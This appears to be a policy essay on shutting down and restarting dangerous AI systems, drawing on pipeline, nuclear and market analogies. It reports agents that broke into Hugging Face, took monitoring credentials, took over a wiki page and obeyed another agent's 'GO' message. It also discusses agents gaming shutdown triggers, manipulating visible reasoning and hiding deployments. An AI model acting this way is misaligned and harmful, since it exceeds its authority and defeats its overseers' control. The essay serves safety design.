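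Many AI systems are cheaper to pause than a pipeline. Colonial's staff drove more than 29,000 miles to inspect the line before and during its restart, whereas an AI developer can often halt a test within minutes and later repeat it or continue from a saved version. If a pause costs a hundredth as much as a pipeline shutdown and the possible harm is equally large, the pause is justified even when the harm is a hundredth as likely. AI companies running internal tests therefore have less excuse for waiting than Enbridge or Colonial had. This advantage shrinks once hospitals and banks depend on a system. Colonial's customers had relied on its pipeline for more than 50 years and had no adequate substitute.

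Pipeline companies have the advantage of knowing where their pipelines are. Colonial's staff confirmed within 15 minutes that the entire pipeline was off, whereas in July OpenAI at first missed a running version of its own model.

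## Should the decision to stop be left to people?

People should decide in advance what will trigger the shutdown of a dangerous AI system, and they should decide when it may restart. The shutdown itself is often safer if it happens automatically, or under a rule that ends the activity unless somebody objects in time, because a company's staff may see the danger clearly and still have sound business reasons to wait.

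### Who pays if nobody stops

The comparison of costs in the last two sections amounts to a rule. Stop when

**probability of harm × size of harm > cost of stopping.**

Suppose a system might cause a loss of $10 billion, and stopping it would cost $20 million. Stopping is worthwhile once the probability of the loss is above 0.2 percent.

That threshold counts everyone's losses. A developer that would bear only 1 percent of them has $100 million at stake, so its own threshold is 20 percent. If the probability is 5 percent, the public would want the system stopped, but the company would do better to keep it running. This can happen even if nobody at the company is careless or misreads the evidence. A developer may bear only a small share of the losses because much of the damage from an AI accident would fall on strangers, who may struggle to prove who caused it, and because a company cannot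 lose more than it owns.

Competition raises the company's threshold for stopping. Suppose a stop would also send $30 million of business to a rival. The public loses little, because those customers still get a service, but the company would weigh a $50 million cost of stopping against its $100 million loss if the harm occurs. It would stop only once the chance of harm reached 50%. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were deciding how far to slow down while both prepared for expected stock market listings.

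Developers also face some pressure to stop. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. The company had already lost its head of safety systems and several other safety staff. The law could also make developers pay for more of the damage they cause. If the developer in the example had to bear half the loss, its threshold would fall to 0.4 percent, close to the public's.

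A long pause may harm the public as well as reduce the developer's revenue. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks the best argument for training smarter models quickly is that people need them to build defences. But Pachocki also wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

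### Would a company stop a system it had caught?

Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, argued in 2024 that a company that caught its own AI trying to escape might well keep it in use. His post "Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?" describes a company whose safety staff want to withdraw the model. Their colleagues can reply that the attempt was a fluke, or that the model was imitating science fiction, and a single transcript won't settle the matter. The model is also very useful, and competitors with similar models are not stopping.

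The months after July 2026 offer a partial test of leaving the decision to people. OpenAI shut down the research prototype behind the attack and also paused much of its other work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company first paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the other work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety.

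Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on August 7, OpenAI determined that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" threshold for hacking, and that it slowed the release. About four weeks later, OpenAI began releasing Astra with a "critical" rating. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in response.

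Anthropic said in mid-August that its safeguards made it unnecessary to pause its most capable models. But it did interrupt some testing and training after its models broke into real systems.

| Company | What it paused | For how long | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Release of Astra from early September |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on August 26 | Smaller runs to check behaviour and safeguards |
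| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, after the September incident | Until late October | Training under stronger containment |
| Anthropic | Hacking tests of unreleased models | Briefly for internal tests; all had resumed by August 31 | Tests with new safeguards |
| Anthropic | Riskier training environments | Several weeks | Most training had resumed by August 31 |

So both companies did stop valuable work, which is more than one would expect from Shlegeris's argument. In May, OpenAI's staff saw agents on the internet without permission and stopped nothing, but in September the company halted its most important training because of limited access by one model.

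But neither company had to withdraw a product that customers were paying for. The prototype that OpenAI locked away was never meant for sale. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took a smaller part in the attack, was on sale, and OpenAI reports that the incident did not affect the availability of its products. OpenAI had a reasonable argument for keeping Sol available, because the commercial version runs with safeguards that were switched off for the test. Still, the company kept the model that earned money, so Shlegeris's harder case remains untested.

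The July incident was also public. Hugging Face had announced the break-in before OpenAI knew it was responsible, and state attorneys general and members of Congress soon took an interest. Such publicity makes a developer bear a larger share of the harm. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent. It is harder to know how a company would respond to an incident that no outsider had noticed. Kahn reports that evidence emerged in early September of an incident OpenAI had not disclosed, in which another group of its agents had taken over a German wiki page.

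### Was the response enough?

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the August pause a positive sign and a possible guide for handling future safety concerns. She thinks companies should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards rather than slow down for a fixed period. Freedman considered the pause a legitimate effort but told Axios that how long such efforts last will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "I think it is a good time to slow down" in an interview quoted by thezvi.

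Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, took a much darker view of the incident. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes her as saying it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that by about the end of February 2027, frontier agents will probably be able to keep a hidden deployment running inside an AI company. They could then weaken the monitoring and recruit more capable models as the company built them. She doubts people will get another warning as clear as this one, because agents trying to hide from human investigators could do it better.

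Her percentage is an impression, and using it in the decision rule would be a mistake. The July agents did not try very hard to hide from people, and nobody has shown that they wanted lasting control of OpenAI. Her argument about evidence is stronger. If agents can tamper with the monitoring, a quiet period is no longer good evidence that harm is unlikely, so a company should stop on weaker signs than it otherwise would. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted that public evidence did not rule out hidden copies left on OpenAI's systems after July 12, though he doubted there were any.

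*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises OpenAI for treating the problem as mostly an ordinary matter of better security and monitoring. That may be too harsh, because the company also changed how it trains its agents, for example by rewarding them more widely for recognising a broken task and stopping safely. But the August pause was probably too short by Toner's standard. A model was back on the internet within weeks, although this time its access was limited and the company's response was much stronger.

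### How a reactor trips

Other industries automate some urgent stops so that they do not depend on somebody who would rather keep going. In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type of nuclear power reactor, electrically powered drives hold control rods above the core. Several sensors measure each important quantity, such as temperature, pressure or coolant flow. If the readings from, for example, two of four sensors pass a set limit, the protection system cuts power to the drives. The rods fall into the core within a few seconds and absorb the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going.

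Nobody has to approve a nuclear reactor's automatic shutdown, called a trip. One broken sensor can't cause or prevent a trip, and a power failure also makes the control rods fall into the core. The reactor is still dangerous after a trip because radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat, at first about 6 or 7 percent of the reactor's full power, so pumps have to keep cooling the core.

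On March 28, 1979, the reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shut down automatically about eight seconds after the trouble began. A relief valve then stuck open, and cooling water escaped. The emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes in, but the operators soon cut back the flow. They believed from one gauge that there was too much water, and they had been trained to avoid overfilling the system. A light on the control panel seemed to show that the relief valve was closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. About half the core melted. The presidential commission that investigated concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

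Even if an automatic stop works perfectly, people can therefore still undo the protection that follows it. For an AI agent, that protection includes cancelling its passwords and isolating the machines it used. The automatic stop should include those steps, and no single engineer should be able to reverse them. Operators also need to check that the processes have ended. On July 23, OpenAI reported that all work with the prototype's family had stopped, but one version was still running.

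### Pauses in financial markets

On May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, in what became known as the Flash Crash. Much of the selling was in a futures contract tied to the S&P 500 share index. At 2:45:28 p.m., software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange detected that further orders could set off a steep fall and paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The pause gave buyers time to return, and when trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise. Many individual shares traded elsewhere without such a pause, and some kept falling, in a few cases to a cent.

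China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on January 4, 2016. A 5 percent fall in the CSI 300 share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day. The index reached both limits that day. It reached both again on January 7, and the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the mechanism that evening. It blamed a "magnet effect", in which investors who see a limit approaching hurry to sell before they are locked in, driving prices towards the limit.

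The Chicago pause ended almost before traders could react to it. The Chinese limits changed how people behaved before trading stopped, because the limits were visible and close together, and it was costly to be unable to trade once a limit was hit.

AI agents could also produce a magnet effect. An agent that has learned what will end its run might stay just below the limit, or rush to finish before reaching it. Training makes this more likely if the agent loses its reward when it is stopped, because it then learns to avoid being stopped instead of avoiding the behaviour. Anthropic modified the version of its automatic monitor that it uses in training to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Staff may also adapt, for instance by splitting a large experiment into parts that each stay under the limit.

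### What would set off an automatic shutdown?

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) sets the goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", within a system of graded responses. OpenAI has not published the exact triggers, but it plans to rank behaviours by severity, including attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents and bypassing another company's security controls.

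Anthropic already uses a small automatic shutoff in its internal hacking tests. If its classifier detects a model aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape or unexpectedly reaching the internet, the software blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A shutoff like this would have been useful at OpenAI on July 8, when agents got back onto the internet three days before the breach.

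An unexpected internet connection is a good trigger for shutdown because network equipment can detect it regardless of what the agent writes about its intentions. Triggers that depend on an agent's written reasoning are likely to become less reliable. Pachocki warns that models such as Astra can manipulate this reasoning, and that some models can complete complex tasks without writing out any reasoning.

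Reactor designers reduce false shutdowns by requiring more than one sensor to detect a problem, and AI developers could do the same. Suppose two monitors each catch 90 percent of dangerous sessions and wrongly flag 1 percent of harmless ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will flag only 0.01 percent of the harmless sessions, but also only 81 percent of the dangerous ones. Their mistakes are more likely to be unrelated if one monitor is a network sensor and the other is a model that reads transcripts.

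A trip should shut down more of the system when the alert is more reliable. In the earlier false-alarm example, 0.9 percent of a single monitor's alerts were real, compared with 45 percent after a strict second check. If a dangerous session would do $10 million of harm, acting on an alert is worth up to $90,000 in the first case and $4.5 million in the second. Either alert justifies ending one task that cost a few hundred dollars to run, but only the second justifies halting a whole cluster at a cost of $1 million. This is a good reason for OpenAI's graded approach. Monitoring is expensive even without false trips, since OpenAI estimates it adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

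People could also trip the mechanism on purpose. An attacker who knew the trigger could shut down a company's service without gaining control of it, much as a planted stop request can halt a single agent. An agent might do the same to end a competing agent's work, or cause so many false alarms that staff switch the mechanism off. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. A more deliberate group of agents might have used such access to create false alerts or suppress real ones.

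A developer can limit this risk by running the automatic trip on separate computers with separate passwords, and by stopping only the activity that produced the signal. If customers depend on a service, the trip could move them to a weaker model instead of cutting them off. Automatic trips are easiest to justify in internal tests and training, where a mistaken stop mostly delays the company's work.

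### Stopping unless somebody objects

A developer could also have software stop the activity after a fixed time unless a person objects. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is close to this, but a person still has to carry out the pause. Stopping will be the default only once the company finishes its planned software for ending tests when nobody answers a page.

| Rule | If nobody answers | If staff explain away a real alert | If the alarm is false |
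|---|---|---|---|
| A person must order the stop | The activity continues | The activity continues | Nothing is lost except the time spent checking |
| The activity stops unless a person objects | It stops at the deadline | It continues | It continues if someone objects in time |
| Automatic trip | It stops at once | It stops at once | It stops, and someone has to restart it |

Stopping by default helps most when people are asleep, busy or unwilling to take responsibility. On July 19, a 30-minute deadline would have ended OpenAI's tests about two hours before the agents were reading the stored secrets, if the software had linked the alert to the right runs. On June 27, it would have made little difference, because staff responded and would presumably have objected to stopping.

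Anthropic has had trouble with objections too. Its monitors flagged faulty training environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the grounds for dismissing a flag. Under a default rule, anyone who objects to an alert should have to show that it is false, not merely offer an explanation for it. A second person from outside the project should agree, and the company should record both names.

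Choosing a waiting period also means accepting the harm that can happen during it. Knight Capital was losing money so fast in 2012 that a 30-minute wait would have cost about $300 million. A default rule suits slower incidents, like an agent gradually collecting passwords, while an action that could do irreversible damage in minutes needs an immediate automatic shutdown. In both cases people still make the important judgement, but they make it beforehand, when nobody is under pressure to save a particular experiment.

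### Who may restart

Restarting deserves more human attention than stopping because there is usually time to think, but it tends to get less. At the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, the automatic shutdown system failed on February 25, 1983, and an operator shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later. Investigators discovered that the system had also failed three days earlier. Nobody had noticed because an operator had pressed the manual button at almost the same moment as the automatic system should have worked, so the plant had restarted with a broken safety system. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission later required plants to have a programme for reviewing each unplanned shutdown before restarting.

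OpenAI made a similar mistake on July 7, when it restarted its hacking tests after fixing one service. It was more careful when it restarted in October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company moved training into offline environments and used its strongest models to attack them. Those models looked for ways to escape the virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks, as the agents had done in the summer.

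The company still decided for itself when the result was good enough. At OpenAI, a group of safety leaders advises management and a board committee oversees safety, but both are inside the organisation. The company's threshold differs from the public's as much for restarting as for stopping. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* proposes a stricter minimum response when a model seriously tries to escape or sabotage research in normal use. The company would disclose the attempt and halt almost all use of models at least as capable. It could resume only if an independent group of experts judged that using the model was the best way to reduce risk. According to the post, companies probably won't be this responsible.

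Requiring outside approval to restart after every false alarm would be far too slow, and staff would soon ask for looser limits. An engineer who records the cause should be able to restart a single task. Restarting a model that has broken into another company's systems should require outside approval, and a delay of a few days is usually acceptable once the system is off.

The approval must also be genuine. During the July attack, one agent hesitated because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. A restart order should therefore carry a digital signature made with a key that no agent can access.
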